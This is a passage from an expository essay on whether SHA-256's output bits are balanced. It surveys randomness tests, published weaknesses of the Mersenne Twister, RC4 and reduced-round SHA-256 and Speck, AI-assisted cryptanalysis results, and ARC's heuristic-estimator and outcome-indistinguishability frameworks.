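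The suite also has faults. NIST (2022) decided to revise it after a public review, but in March 2026 NIST's download page still offered the version of April 2010. *Testing the tests*, an analysis meant to support the revision, lists imprecise probability constants, wrong example calculations and bugs in the reference program. The suite uses the constants to compare each string with the results expected from coin flips. If they are slightly off, a long enough run of tests will reject good generators or pass bad ones.

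TestU01, a software library by Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard, includes larger collections of tests called SmallCrush, Crush and BigCrush. The choice of tests can matter, as the next generator shows.

### The Mersenne Twister

Many programming languages, including Python, have used the Mersenne Twister as their default generator. Its standard version keeps a list of 624 words of 32 bits each. To produce an output, it takes the next word from the list and scrambles it with a few shifts and XORs, a step called tempering. When it reaches the end of the list, it computes new words from the old ones.

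The generator's output bits are almost exactly balanced. Every operation in the generator is a shift, an XOR or a selection of fixed bits, so each output bit is the XOR of certain bits of the internal state. Only 19,937 bits of the state affect the output, and the generator excludes the state in which they are all 0. Each output bit is 1 in exactly 2^19936 of the remaining 2^19937 − 1 states. Its share of 1s therefore exceeds one half by about 2^-19938, far less than the typical deviation for a random function on 256-bit inputs.

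The same simplicity makes the generator predictable. Tempering loses no information, so anyone who sees an output can undo the tempering and recover the word it came from. The last tempering step, for example, XORs a word with a copy of itself shifted 18 places to the right. This leaves the top 18 bits unchanged, so repeating the step XORs in the same shifted bits again and restores the other 14. The earlier steps can be undone in a similar way. After 624 consecutive outputs, an observer has the whole list and can compute every later output.

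Predicting only the next number takes even less data. The 625th word depends only on the top bit of the first word, the lower 31 bits of the second word, and the 398th word, so someone who kept only those three of the first 624 outputs could still compute the 625th with certainty.

A test that examines only short stretches of output misses this relation. Each new value of any one output bit is the XOR of a fixed selection of that bit's previous 19,937 values, and a standard algorithm can find this linear rule from about 40,000 values. NIST's suite includes a test for linear rules but applies it to blocks of at most 5,000 bits, where the output looks as complicated as coin flips. The larger TestU01 collections use much longer sequences, and the Mersenne Twister fails them. Both results are correct for the tests used, so a list of passed tests gives a cryptographer little information about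 what an attacker could do.

### The second byte of RC4

The Mersenne Twister's bits are balanced but predictable. In RC4, the estimate of balance itself turned out to be wrong.

RC4 is a stream cipher. It turns a secret key into a long sequence of bytes called the keystream and encrypts a message by XORing it with the keystream. A byte has 256 possible values, so the presumption gives each value a probability of 1/256. In *A Practical Attack on Broadcast RC4* (2001), Mantin and Shamir reported that the second byte of the keystream is 0 with about twice that probability. A short argument about RC4's internal state explains why.

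RC4 keeps the numbers 0 to 255 in a shuffled list S, whose order depends on the key, along with two positions, i and j, that start at 0. To produce each keystream byte it performs four operations, with all additions modulo 256:

1. Add 1 to i.
2. Add S[i] to j.
3. Swap S[i] and S[j].
4. Output the entry at position S[i] + S[j].

Suppose the shuffled list has a 0 at position 2, and let X be the entry at position 1. For the first byte, i becomes 1 and j becomes X, so the swap moves the value X to position X. For the second byte, i becomes 2. The entry there is 0, so j stays at X, and the swap puts X at position 2 and 0 at position X. RC4 adds these two entries to get X, and outputs the entry at position X, which is 0.

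For example, let S[1] = 5, S[2] = 0 and S[5] = 9. After the first byte, S[1] is 9 and S[5] is 5. On the second byte, j remains 5, so S[2] becomes 5 and S[5] becomes 0. The output is S[5 + 0], which is 0. The argument works for every X except 2, because the first swap then moves the 0 away from position 2.

If the key leaves the list in a uniformly random order, position 2 holds the 0 with probability 1/256, and the second byte is then almost certainly 0. In the other 255 cases out of 256, the presumption still gives a probability of 1/256. The total is

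1/256 + (255/256)(1/256) = 511/65,536

or about 1/128. The exception for X = 2 occurs in only one of every 255 lists with a 0 at position 2, so it hardly changes the figure.

This also unbalances the individual bits. When the special case occurs, all eight bits of the second byte are 0, and otherwise each is presumed to be 1 half the time. The leftmost bit is therefore 1 with probability 255/512, or about 49.8 percent. Before this discovery, people would have said that bit is 1 half the time, for the same reason they say it about SHA-256.

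Counting zero bytes reveals the weakness with far fewer keys than counting 1s in a single bit. If the presumption is right, the second byte should be zero for about ten of 2,560 random keys, with a standard deviation of about three. RC4 produces about twenty zeros. A bias of 0.2 percentage points in one bit equals one standard error only after about 65,000 keys, so someone who tested only the leftmost bit could easily have missed it.

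An attacker can use the extra zeros when someone sends the same message to many recipients under different keys. Whenever the second keystream byte is 0, the second byte of the encrypted message is the same as the second byte of the original. The original value therefore appears there about twice as often as any other, and the attacker can identify it by counting. Later attacks used biases in RC4 to recover messages protected by TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

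The corrected figure of 1/128 is also a heuristic estimate. It presumes that the key puts S in a uniformly random order and that the second byte is not otherwise biased toward or away from 0. An estimate like the one described for SHA-256 would have left out the relation, because it would treat j, the entry at position 2 and the final lookup as unrelated. Once someone notices the effect of a 0 at position 2, the same kind of reasoning gives 1/128 in one line.

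The presumption also had to be revised more than once. Mantin and Shamir, who had just found this bias, claimed that the later bytes did not share it. Ten years later, Maitra, Paul and Sen Gupta (2011) proved in *Attack on Broadcast RC4 Revisited* that bytes 3 to 255 are also biased toward 0.

### Differences in Speck

RC4's weakness is simple enough to describe in a paragraph once someone has found it. Researchers have also trained neural networks to find relations automatically, often using Speck-32/64, a small block cipher with 32-bit blocks, 64-bit keys and 22 rounds. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues credit Gohr's 2019 neural distinguisher for Speck with starting the use of machine learning for this kind of cryptanalysis (*CryptanalysisBench*, 2026). A neural distinguisher is a network that learns from labeled examples to act as a distinguisher.

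In differential cryptanalysis, the underlying method, an analyst encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and examines how the results differ. If encryptions of different messages were unrelated random blocks, any particular difference between them would occur with probability about 2^-32. A distinguisher for Speck takes two encrypted blocks and predicts whether the original messages had the chosen difference.

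One can trace a well-chosen difference through a round of Speck by hand. Speck splits its block into two 16-bit halves. Each round rotates the left half right by 7 places, adds the right half to it, and XORs in a round key. It then rotates the right half left by 2 places and XORs the new left half into it. Suppose two messages differ only in the seventh bit from the right of the left half. The rotation moves that bit to the top of the half. Addition discards any carry out of the top bit, so the difference stays in that bit. After one round, the two encryptions differ in exactly the top bit of each half, whatever the key.

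In round 2 the rotation moves one of those differences to the middle of the left half. With probability 1/2 it changes no carry there and stays confined to a few known bits. The same kind of calculation gives a probability of 1/4 for the most convenient outcome in round 3 and 1/16 in round 4. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/128 for one particular difference after four rounds, which is about 34 million times 2^-32.

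Cryptanalysts presume that the rounds are independent when they do that multiplication. They use the presumption of independence to design attacks as well as to argue that a function has no bias.

A distinguisher that accepts only when it sees the predicted difference has an accuracy of about 1/2 + p/2, where p is the probability of that difference and half the pairs are unrelated. It can do better by undoing part of the last round. Each round ends by XORing the left half into the rotated right half, so XORing the two halves of an encrypted block gives the previous right half, still rotated, without the key. The distinguisher can then look for the difference predicted for the right half one round earlier.

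| Rounds | Chance of the predicted difference | Accuracy using it | Accuracy after undoing part of the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 56% | 75% |
| 4 | 1/128 | 50.4% | 56% |

These are rough figures for two very simple tests. A network could do much better, because it can combine evidence from many possible differences and from the values of the blocks themselves. Training it requires only many labeled encrypted pairs, which anyone can produce by running the cipher. If the network's accuracy on fresh pairs exceeds one half by more than chance would explain, the presumption has failed for that number of rounds. Like any result from sampling, the accuracy alone doesn't show which relation is responsible.

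The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of rounds grows. According to a table that Fluri and colleagues compiled, the best known attack on Speck-32/64 by any method reaches 14 of the 22 rounds. It needs 2^30.26 blocks of data, about 30 percent of all 32-bit blocks, and about 2^60.58 steps of computation.

### Transformers that predict weak generators

Other experiments train transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict a generator's next output, as in the next-bit test. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained them on linear congruential generators with multiplier a, added constant c and modulus m. The network is given the beginning of a sequence whose a and c did not occur in training, and has to continue it. Since it can't have memorized the sequence, it must infer the rule from the numbers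 it is given.

With a fixed modulus, this worked for values of m up to 2^32. When the modulus was also new, the network had to infer it, and Tao and colleagues report success only up to 2^16. They examined the network's internal representations and attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They found that the network had learned to factor the modulus and to represent numbers digit by digit.

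A small generator shows why this helps. With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, starting from 1, the sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then it repeats. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once, so each of the four bits is 1 exactly half the time. The lowest bit nevertheless alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The lowest two bits repeat every four steps, and the lowest three every eight. The top bit looks more irregular, but its second eight values are the first eight with every bit flipped. A predictor that writes the numbers in binary can therefore learn the short cycles first and use them to work out the longer ones. The modulus 16 has only the factor 2, repeated four times. For other moduli, the useful digits depend on the factors, which is why factoring m is a sensible thing for the network to learn.

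Permuted congruential generators hide these cycles. They update a hidden number by the same linear rule, but before output they scramble it with shifts, XORs and rotations and discard some of the bits. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks with up to 50 million parameters on as many as 5 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads. The networks predicted unseen sequences from several versions of the generator, with moduli up to 2^22. To the researchers' surprise, the predictions were reliable even when the generator output only one bit at a time. One network could also learn several generators together, and what it learned about small moduli could carry over to larger ones.

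Tao and Barkeshli describe these tasks as beyond published classical attacks. But a modulus of 2^22 allows only about 4 million hidden states, while common versions of the generator have at least 2^64. Success at the smaller size proves that those outputs are not pseudorandom, but it doesn't show how much more training the larger size would require. If the networks had failed, that would have been only slight evidence that the generator was secure.

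A transformer may also be able to compute a function without being able to learn it. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that some choice of weights makes a single-layer transformer simulate a linear congruential generator, and that another choice makes a transformer simulate the Mersenne Twister. The proof constructs those weights directly, so it doesn't show whether training on the generators' outputs would find them.

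### Collisions do not reveal a biased bit

Most published attacks on hash functions aim to find collisions and don't test whether each output bit is 1 half the time. In 2017, researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. This showed that SHA-1 is not collision-resistant, but it didn't show that any of its output bits is 1 more than half the time.

A random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs has about 2^255 colliding pairs, so the existence of collisions is not a departure from randomness. An attack is surprising because it finds a collision with much less work than trial and error requires. The pair it finds shows that two inputs have the same leftmost output bit, but the best guess for the fraction of 1s in that position over all inputs remains one half.

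A function can lose its collision resistance with almost no change in its balance. Suppose someone alters SHA-256 on one published message so that its digest equals that of another published message. Everyone then knows a collision, but the output has changed on only one input, so the share of 1s over the 256-bit inputs changes by at most 2^-256. Balance also does not make a function secure, since anyone can run the exactly balanced sixteen-round version of SHA-256 backward.

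Attacks on SHA-256 with fewer rounds (called "steps" in this literature) are still informative, because they show where digests of related messages fail to behave like unrelated random values. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, note that the number of attacked steps had not risen for more than a decade after a 31-step attack in 2013. That attack was theoretical, meaning that it needed less work than trial and error but too much to carry out. A practical version followed in 2024, according to slides by Li (2025), *Practical Collision on SHA-512*.

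| Steps of SHA-256 | Best collision attack | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Practical | 2011 |
| 28 | Practical | 2013 |
| 31 | Theoretical, then practical | 2013, 2024 |
| 35 | Practical | 2026 |
| 36 | About 2^58.1 operations | 2026 |
| 37 | Theoretical | 2026 |
| 38 | About 2^104.3 operations | 2026 |
| 39 to 64 | None known | |

The 35-step result comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. They use two messages whose expanded words differ in only nine places, W4 to W8, W12, W13, W20 and W22. After the first sixteen words, SHA-256 computes each word by the rule

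W_t = σ1(W_(t−2)) + W_(t−7) + σ0(W_(t−15)) + W_(t−16)

where σ1, like σ0, XORs together three shifted or rotated copies of a word. The attackers choose the differences so that they cancel in every other word for as long as possible. For example, W29 depends on both W22 and W13, and a difference in one can offset a difference in the other. The nine differences must also cancel inside the state, so that after W22 the two computations have the same state and receive the same words.

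This stops working at W35. W35 depends on W33, W28, W20 and W19, and only W20 differs between the two messages, so nothing cancels that difference and W35 must differ too. The first 35 steps use W0 to W34, so a collision with this pattern can cover at most 35 steps. Moving all nine differences one place later extends the pattern to 36 steps, two places to 37, and three to 38. Each move leaves more of the attack to chance, and Li and colleagues found the probability at 38 steps too low to use.

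A few days later, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by some of the same researchers, reached 38 steps with a better search for suitable differences. The attack takes an estimated 2^104.3 operations, roughly 14 million times fewer than the 2^128 or so needed for trial and error, but still far beyond any real computer. At 36 steps the estimate is 2^58.1, which suggests that someone could produce an actual collision. The 39 steps in the title refer to SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256 with larger words. At 39 steps of SHA-256, the part of the attack left to chance was again too unlikely to succeed.

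These attacks reach well past round 16, where the proof of exact balance for 256-bit messages ends. Even after 38 rounds, the presumption gives a very bad estimate of how the digests of some carefully chosen pairs of messages are related. A collision attack needs only such pairs, whereas bias in the leftmost bit is averaged over all messages. The attacks therefore don't suggest that the 38-round function is unbalanced, but they show that its rounds mix the message less thoroughly than a random function would.

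### Cryptanalysis with AI

If an overlooked relation in SHA-256 exists, AI systems may help find it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports attacks that the AI company's researchers developed with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The gains were small for hash functions. The post mentions, without details, improvements of less than a factor of ten in attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, a hash function designed for cryptographic proofs. It reports no result on SHA-256.

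The main results concern other designs, and one is a good example of an overlooked relation. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. In about 60 hours, the model found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind it. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38. The other main result makes an attack on 7 of AES's 10 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster, although the attack still needs an impossible amount of data. The model's first responses were that there was nothing to find in AES, and it made progress only after a researcher prompted it to keep looking for new ideas.

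The cryptographer JP Aumasson considers the results noteworthy but no threat to ciphers in use. In Aumasson (2026), *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, he suggests that the negative result for AES may matter more, since the model found no stronger attack on the reduced version, let alone one on the full cipher. How reassuring this is depends on how good the model is at finding such attacks.

Fluri and colleagues built their benchmark to measure that ability. It has 191 tasks, including 50 hash functions that lost the competition to become SHA-3, a newer NIST standard. A model submits an attack program, and the benchmark tests it on a fresh instance. Forty-nine of the schemes have known practical attacks, and the five models tested each broke 32 to 42 of them. The researchers had found no published practical attack on the other 142, but the models each broke the full-strength versions of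 6 to 12 of them.

Some of those attacks appear to be new. Two models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, from the same two queries. The counts for weakened versions of the schemes, between 24 and 61, are harder to interpret because weakening a scheme sometimes introduced a bug that a model exploited. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, whose model Mythos 5 scored highest, but anyone can rerun the successful programs. The standard goal in attacking a hash function is to find a collision, so even complete success would not show whether the output bits are balanced.

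Researchers can check an attack by running it only when the attack is practical. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so its success was easy to confirm. The AES attack can't be run, and after the model had spent a week on it, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The same limit applies to a claimed bias in SHA-256. If the claim were that the leftmost bit is 1 too often by one part in 100,000, anybody could test it with the 2^40 messages from the start of this section. Testing a claimed bias of 2^-60 by counting would take about 2^118 messages, so other cryptographers would have to check the argument instead.

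## Accepting the estimate because no known argument changes it

When a possible bias is too small to find by counting, people can only weigh the arguments for and against it. The derivation for SHA-256 gives one half, and no widely known argument gives a different value. One could accept an estimate on those grounds, provided that further arguments don't change it. Christiano and colleagues state a version of this standard precisely enough to examine.

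### The stability standard

They start with a quantity, an estimate of it, and an informal argument that leads to the estimate. The quantity might be the share of inputs for which the leftmost bit of SHA-256 is 1, with an estimate of one half. Someone then writes the informal argument in the formal language that a heuristic estimator accepts. The estimator meets the standard on this example if

for some formal version π of the argument, every set of arguments that contains π leads to an estimate close to the original one.

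In the formal version, the estimate has to hold up, as a proof would, against anything anyone adds, including arguments chosen to mislead.

Christiano and colleagues use this standard to test estimators. They choose examples where a significant revision to the estimate would be very surprising, such as the number of twin primes. If a further argument changes the estimate in one of these examples, they conclude that the argument is probably spurious and that the estimator should have ignored it. An estimator with the expected answers written into it would pass on any fixed list, so they also want to test estimators on examples that the designers have not seen.

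To apply the standard to SHA-256, we have to use it in reverse and trust the estimate because no known argument changes it. This requires an estimator that reliably gives each new argument its proper weight. Nobody has one, so we have to rely on the judgment of cryptographers instead. This is somewhat circular, because an example qualifies for the test only if experts already expect its estimate to last.

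### How far the SHA-256 estimates can move

How close the estimate must stay to its original value depends on the problem. For the 63 percent estimate that some 256-bit input hashes to all zeros, Christiano and colleagues contrasted easy revisions of about 2^-256 with a major one of 2^-128. Anyone can hash one input almost instantly, and if the digest is not all zeros, one of the 2^256 chances is gone and the estimate falls by about 0.37 × 2^-256. Lowering the estimate by 2^-128 in the same way would require hashing about 2^129 inputs, work that a short argument with the same effect would replace.

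Read literally, though, the standard can't hold for this estimate. If some input gives all zeros, hashing it is a short argument that raises the estimate from 63 percent to 100. If no input does, the list of all 2^256 hashes is a very long argument that lowers it to 0. The standard makes sense here only if we limit it to arguments someone could realistically find, so it depends on computing power, as the security of a generator does.

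The estimate for the leftmost bit is much harder to change. If SHA-256 resembles a random function, even the complete list of hashes would move the estimated share by only about 2^-129. A partial list could move it further. Someone who presented only the roughly 2^255 inputs that give a 1 would raise the estimate to three quarters, but they would have to find those inputs first. With 2^60 hand-picked inputs, they could move it by only 2^-197.

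### Valid arguments can make an estimate worse

One might expect an estimate to improve with every valid argument, as long as nobody chooses the arguments to mislead. This isn't so, and Christiano and colleagues give an example from Fermat's last theorem. They estimate the chance that a^4 + b^4 = c^4 has a solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence gives 2.8 percent, and four further considerations change it:

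| Consideration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence alone | 2.8% |
| No solution has a = 6 and b no larger than 6 | 2.3% |
| Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so one only needs to look for solutions without a common factor | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common at the low end of each range | 1.7% |
| Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

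The equation has no solutions, so the right answer is 0. All four considerations are valid, but the last two move the estimate away from 0.

A person who chooses which arguments to present can do this on purpose. The digest of "abc", printed in the first section, consists of eight 32-bit words. Without looking at any of them, we would estimate that 4 begin with the bit 1. The true number is 6, because only the two words that start with the hexadecimal digits 4 and 5 begin with a 0.

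Someone who wants a low estimate reveals just those two words. The other six still count for one half each, so the estimate falls to 3. Someone who wants a high estimate reveals only the six words that begin with a 1, and the estimate rises to 7. Both have told the truth, but neither estimate matches the true count of 6. The errors can be larger when we estimate the number of 1s in all 256 bits of the digest. The initial estimate is 128 and the true number is 120, but revealing only the 0s gives an estimate of 60 and revealing only the 1s gives 188.

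ARC uses a similar sum to explain how an estimator should respond to honest arguments. The sum adds the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Each digit averages 4.5 by default, so the estimate starts at 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for 102 is 4, which returns it to 90. After seeing only the first digit, the estimator should also forecast 90.5 for its next estimate, because if it could predict which way the estimate would move, it should have moved it already. This rule fails if we know that the person revealing the digits chooses which ones to reveal and wants a high total, because we can then predict that the next digit will probably be above 4.5.

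Selected examples mislead an inductive reasoner far more than a deductive one. Someone can collect a million messages whose hash has leftmost bit 1 by hashing about two million and discarding the rest. An inductive reasoner who took these messages for a fair sample would conclude that the bit is almost always 1, while a deductive reasoner would hardly change their estimate of the share of inputs for which it is 1.

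### Debate does not remove the problem

A natural remedy is to let two people argue, one for a high estimate and one for a low one. Christiano and colleagues show that this can fail too. Their example is an infinite sum, but a finite version works similarly. Suppose a sum has 900 terms, of which 300 are 2 and 600 are −1, so the true total is 0. The estimate counts each term as 0, the average, until someone computes it. The two sides take turns revealing one term each. The high side raises the estimate by 2 each turn and the low side lowers it by only 1, so after 300 turns each the estimate is 300. If the terms were random, the total would typically miss 0 by about 42. The low side can then bring the estimate back to 0, but only by revealing all 300 remaining terms.

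In the infinite version, the terms gradually shrink, so the true total is almost certainly finite. But the side with the more valuable terms never runs out of them, so the estimate grows without limit. Proving bounds on the answer doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected arguments can push the estimate back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly 1 any number of times.

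To correct for selection, an estimator would need information about how someone chose its arguments. For example, if an advocate searched hard for the strongest argument that a number is large and found only a weak one, that is a reason to think the number is not very large. Heuristic estimators, as the paper defines them, cannot make this inference because they take only the arguments as input. Christiano and colleagues think this problem affects only badly behaved quantities like these sums. They say the stability standard would be impossible to meet if the problem affected arbitrary quantities.

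The estimated share of SHA-256 inputs that make the output bit 1 seems safe, at least from a misleading selection of individual hashes, because each hash changes the estimate so little. An argument about the function's structure could change it much more, and no similar calculation limits how far a misleading selection of those arguments could move it.

### Arguments nobody has found yet

Even if we consider only honest arguments, nobody can survey all the ones people might find in the future. We can check only the much weaker claim that no argument found so far changes the estimate.

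The equation a^3 + b^3 = c^3 shows how far a new argument can move an estimate. The same reasoning that gave 2.8 percent for fourth powers gives a probability of 1 that this equation has solutions, although they should be rare. A search of all values up to a million finds none, which is suspicious but not decisive, since it would happen about 5 percent of the time if the estimate were right. Then someone notices a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues regard such a complete reversal as unusual.

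RC4 also passed the weaker test until Mantin and Shamir noticed what happens when the list has a 0 at position 2. Neither estimate, 1/256 for RC4 or 1 in the other case, showed how likely it was to be revised.

### The derivation and the record of failed attacks

Confidence in SHA-256 comes partly from the derivation of the one-half estimate and partly from the failure of many capable people to break the function. The derivation is deductive and is as good now as when NIST published SHA-256, while the failed attacks are inductive evidence that has grown stronger with time.

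The derivation supplies the estimate of one half. A long record of failure to find collisions can't, because it would be compatible with an output bit that is always 1. But the derivation doesn't distinguish well between good functions and bad ones, because the same kind of reasoning gives one half for a carelessly designed function that nobody has studied. When Christiano and colleagues say that a large revision for SHA-256 would be a major development, they must be relying on more than the presumption of independence, since the presumption alone would support the same claim about any circuit that looked equally complicated.

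How much the failed searches should count depends on how likely they were to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose a cryptographer initially assigns a 10 percent chance that an overlooked relation biases the leftmost bit. If the searches had a 90 percent chance of finding such a relation, their failure lowers the estimate to about 1 percent. If they had only a 20 percent chance, it falls to about 8 percent.

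For very small biases, the lower figure seems more realistic. Most published attacks are collision attacks, and a bias of 2^-60 might be of little use to an attacker. The record is also incomplete, because people rarely publish failed attempts and might keep a successful one secret. A failed attempt is evidence only about the people and tools involved. For example, an AI model found the symmetry in the signature scheme HAWK that expert reviewers had missed. If models that capable search SHA-256 thoroughly and find nothing, their failures should count for more than the same number of earlier ones.

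A purely deductive estimator can't use any of this. The fact that nobody has found a bias doesn't describe an operation in SHA-256 or follow from its specification. An estimator could perhaps accept arguments about the chance that some unnoticed structure exists. Christiano and colleagues consider this possibility, but they ask whether such caution is justified, which depends on whether any structures remain to be found.

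### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) avoids the question of future arguments by considering only what a fixed class of tests can detect. The paper studies algorithms that assign probabilities to one-time events, such as whether a particular patient will survive for five years. If every patient's data are unique, nobody can check such a probability against a frequency. The paper proposes accepting the predictions if no test in a stated class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn with the predicted probabilities.

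In the basic version, someone draws an individual i at random, and the predictor assigns a probability p_i that the outcome is 1. A test A then sees i together with either the real outcome or a simulated one, which is 1 with probability p_i. The predictor passes if, for every test A in the class,

|Pr[A accepts i and the real outcome] − Pr[A accepts i and the simulated outcome]| ≤ ε

The left side is the advantage of a distinguisher, as in the definition of pseudorandom generators. The definition here doesn't require the real outcomes to involve chance. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which half the individuals are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. They say that predicting one half for everybody is then the best that limited computing power allows.

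That sounds very much like a hash bit. Let the individuals be random 256-bit messages, let the outcome be the leftmost bit of the SHA-256 digest, and let the predictor always say one half. The verdict depends on what the tests can see and compute:

| What the test can use | Best advantage against a prediction of one half |
|---|---|
| The output bit alone | About 2^-129 |
| The bit, all but 128 bits of the message, and unlimited computing power | About 2^-65 |
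| The bit, all but 40 bits of the message, and time for 2^40 hashes | About 1 in 2.6 million |
| The bit, all but 10 bits of the message, and time for 1,024 hashes | About 1.2% |
| The bit, the whole message, and time for one hash | 50% |

The last row is exact for all practical purposes. The test hashes the message and accepts if the result matches the bit it received, which always happens with real outcomes and half the time with simulated ones. The other figures are calculated as if SHA-256 were a typical random function. With 10 bits hidden, for example, the test hashes all 1,024 possible messages and accepts if the bit it received matches the more common result. The share of 1s among 1,024 random bits typically differs from one half by a little over one percentage point, which is the test's advantage.

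So one half is a good prediction for someone who doesn't know the message, but a bad one for someone who knows it and can run the function. Some tests fall between these cases because they take the whole message as input but are too small to compute SHA-256. One half passes these tests if no calculation that small can predict the bit from the message. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it. Limiting the tests to this size is also rather artificial, since an ordinary phone can compute the hash.

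Dwork and colleagues show that passing the basic version is closely related to being right on average within many groups. If the class includes a test that accepts when the message belongs to some set and the outcome is 1, and the estimate of one half passes with error ε, then the share of 1s in that set differs from one half by at most ε divided by the fraction of messages in the set. For a set that contains one message in 1,000, such as those that start with a particular pattern, an ε of 2^-30 guarantees that the share is within about one in a million of one half. Balance over all messages would not guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only sets that the tests can recognize. The set of messages whose hash has leftmost bit 1 is not balanced, but recognizing it requires calculating that bit, which small tests can't do.

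### What the tests may learn about the predictor

Dwork and colleagues also vary how much access tests have to the predictor. A test might receive no predictions, the prediction for the individual it is examining, predictions for any individual on request, or the predictor's program. More access doesn't help against a predictor that always outputs one half, because its output is known in advance. For other predictors, access can matter a great deal, because a weak test can use the predictor to do calculations that it couldn't do alone.

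We can adapt their construction to the rounds of SHA-256. Let each individual consist of a message with its sixty-four expanded words, a round number and a bit position, and let the outcome be the bit at that position in the state after that round. Suppose each round has one test, with only enough computing power for a single round. Without access to the predictor, no test could check a bit after round 64.

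With access to the predictor, the test for round 64 can get its estimates for all 256 state bits after round 63, run the last round, and compare the result with the estimates for round 64. Answering one half for round 63 wouldn't avoid this check, because the test for round 63 can check those answers in the same way, using round 62. The checks continue back to round 1, which can be checked from the starting constants. A predictor that passes every test with a small enough ε would have to compute the rounds, even though no test could compute more than one.

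This version ignores errors. Under the standard, a predictor can occasionally be wrong, and a few wrong bits early on could corrupt everything after them. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by using functions, such as counting the fully connected groups in a network, for which a test can recover the correct values from a mostly correct predictor. There is no obvious way to do the same for the rounds of SHA-256.

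Outcome indistinguishability has a fixed class of tests, which is an advantage over the stability standard. A test in the class counts whether or not anyone has thought of it, so the claim about SHA-256 is either true or false today. But this also makes the claim hard to establish, since nobody can try every small test. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor can also pass while being far from the truth. Each message has a definite output bit, so a prediction of one half is always off by one half. Passing shows that the prediction is good enough for an observer limited to these tests, but it doesn't explain why the bit is balanced, whereas the derivation is at least an attempt to explain it.

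### Doubts about the wider program

A more general criticism of ARC's approach is that heuristic arguments may not be a single kind of reasoning that anyone could formalize. ARC is looking for one system that covers both proofs and statistical estimates. A critic can reply that logic and statistics are separate subjects, and that examples such as the twin primes involve both without showing that they belong together. Simple models often fit well, but that doesn't mean there is a general rule for when to use them. On this view, no presumption of independence deserves special treatment. The claim that two bits in a circuit are independent when some other part of it behaves randomly is an ordinary mathematical statement, and anyone who makes it should prove it for that circuit.

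Christiano and colleagues accept part of this. They note that number theorists rely on informal judgment to decide when they can treat the primes as random. They point out that this judgment could not be replaced by a rule that lets people prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, because someone could use that rule to reach any conclusion.

They argue for a general principle mostly on the grounds that the presumption has worked well. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimate they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they can't measure how easily the same methods would support false conclusions.

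They also argue that mathematicians usually find an explanation when a pattern departs from the naive estimate. In 1853, Chebyshev observed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. The explanation took decades to find. Heuristically, the primes and their powers taken together should divide evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often. If every bias has such a reason, then a biased bit in SHA-256 would have one too, and a clever enough cryptanalyst could hope to find it. This is a conjecture about mathematics as a whole, though, and it puts no limit on how long the search would take.

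Only some of this criticism applies to the hash function. The derivation for SHA-256 already combines a proof for the first sixteen rounds with a presumption for the rest. Anyone can follow it without a universal theory of heuristic arguments, and it doesn't depend on whether the twin primes were a good example. The criticism applies more strongly to the stability standard, which is defined in terms of an estimator that may not exist.

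The demand for a separate justification for each circuit applies directly to SHA-256. Success with conjectures about the primes is weak evidence about rounds 17 to 64, because people designed those rounds, whereas the primes are a natural sequence of numbers. The best evidence specific to those rounds is the record of attacks, but most attacks were not meant to test whether an output bit is 1 half the time.

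A bias could also have a reason that nobody can find without knowing a secret. Christiano and colleagues describe a simple case in which someone uses a suitable obfuscator to produce a circuit that outputs 1 on every input except one, and nobody else can efficiently tell it from a circuit that always outputs 1. A small bias could plausibly be hidden in a similar way. The estimate would then be wrong, even though no argument the public could produce would change it. A designer has much less room to hide such a secret in SHA-256, because its specification is short and its constants follow a public recipe.

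## Accepting the estimate because it leaves little surprise

The stability standard depends on arguments that nobody has found yet. We can also judge an estimate by how surprising the known facts remain to someone who accepts it. If the estimate came from a simple argument and the facts are no longer surprising, there may be nothing left to explain.

An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10.

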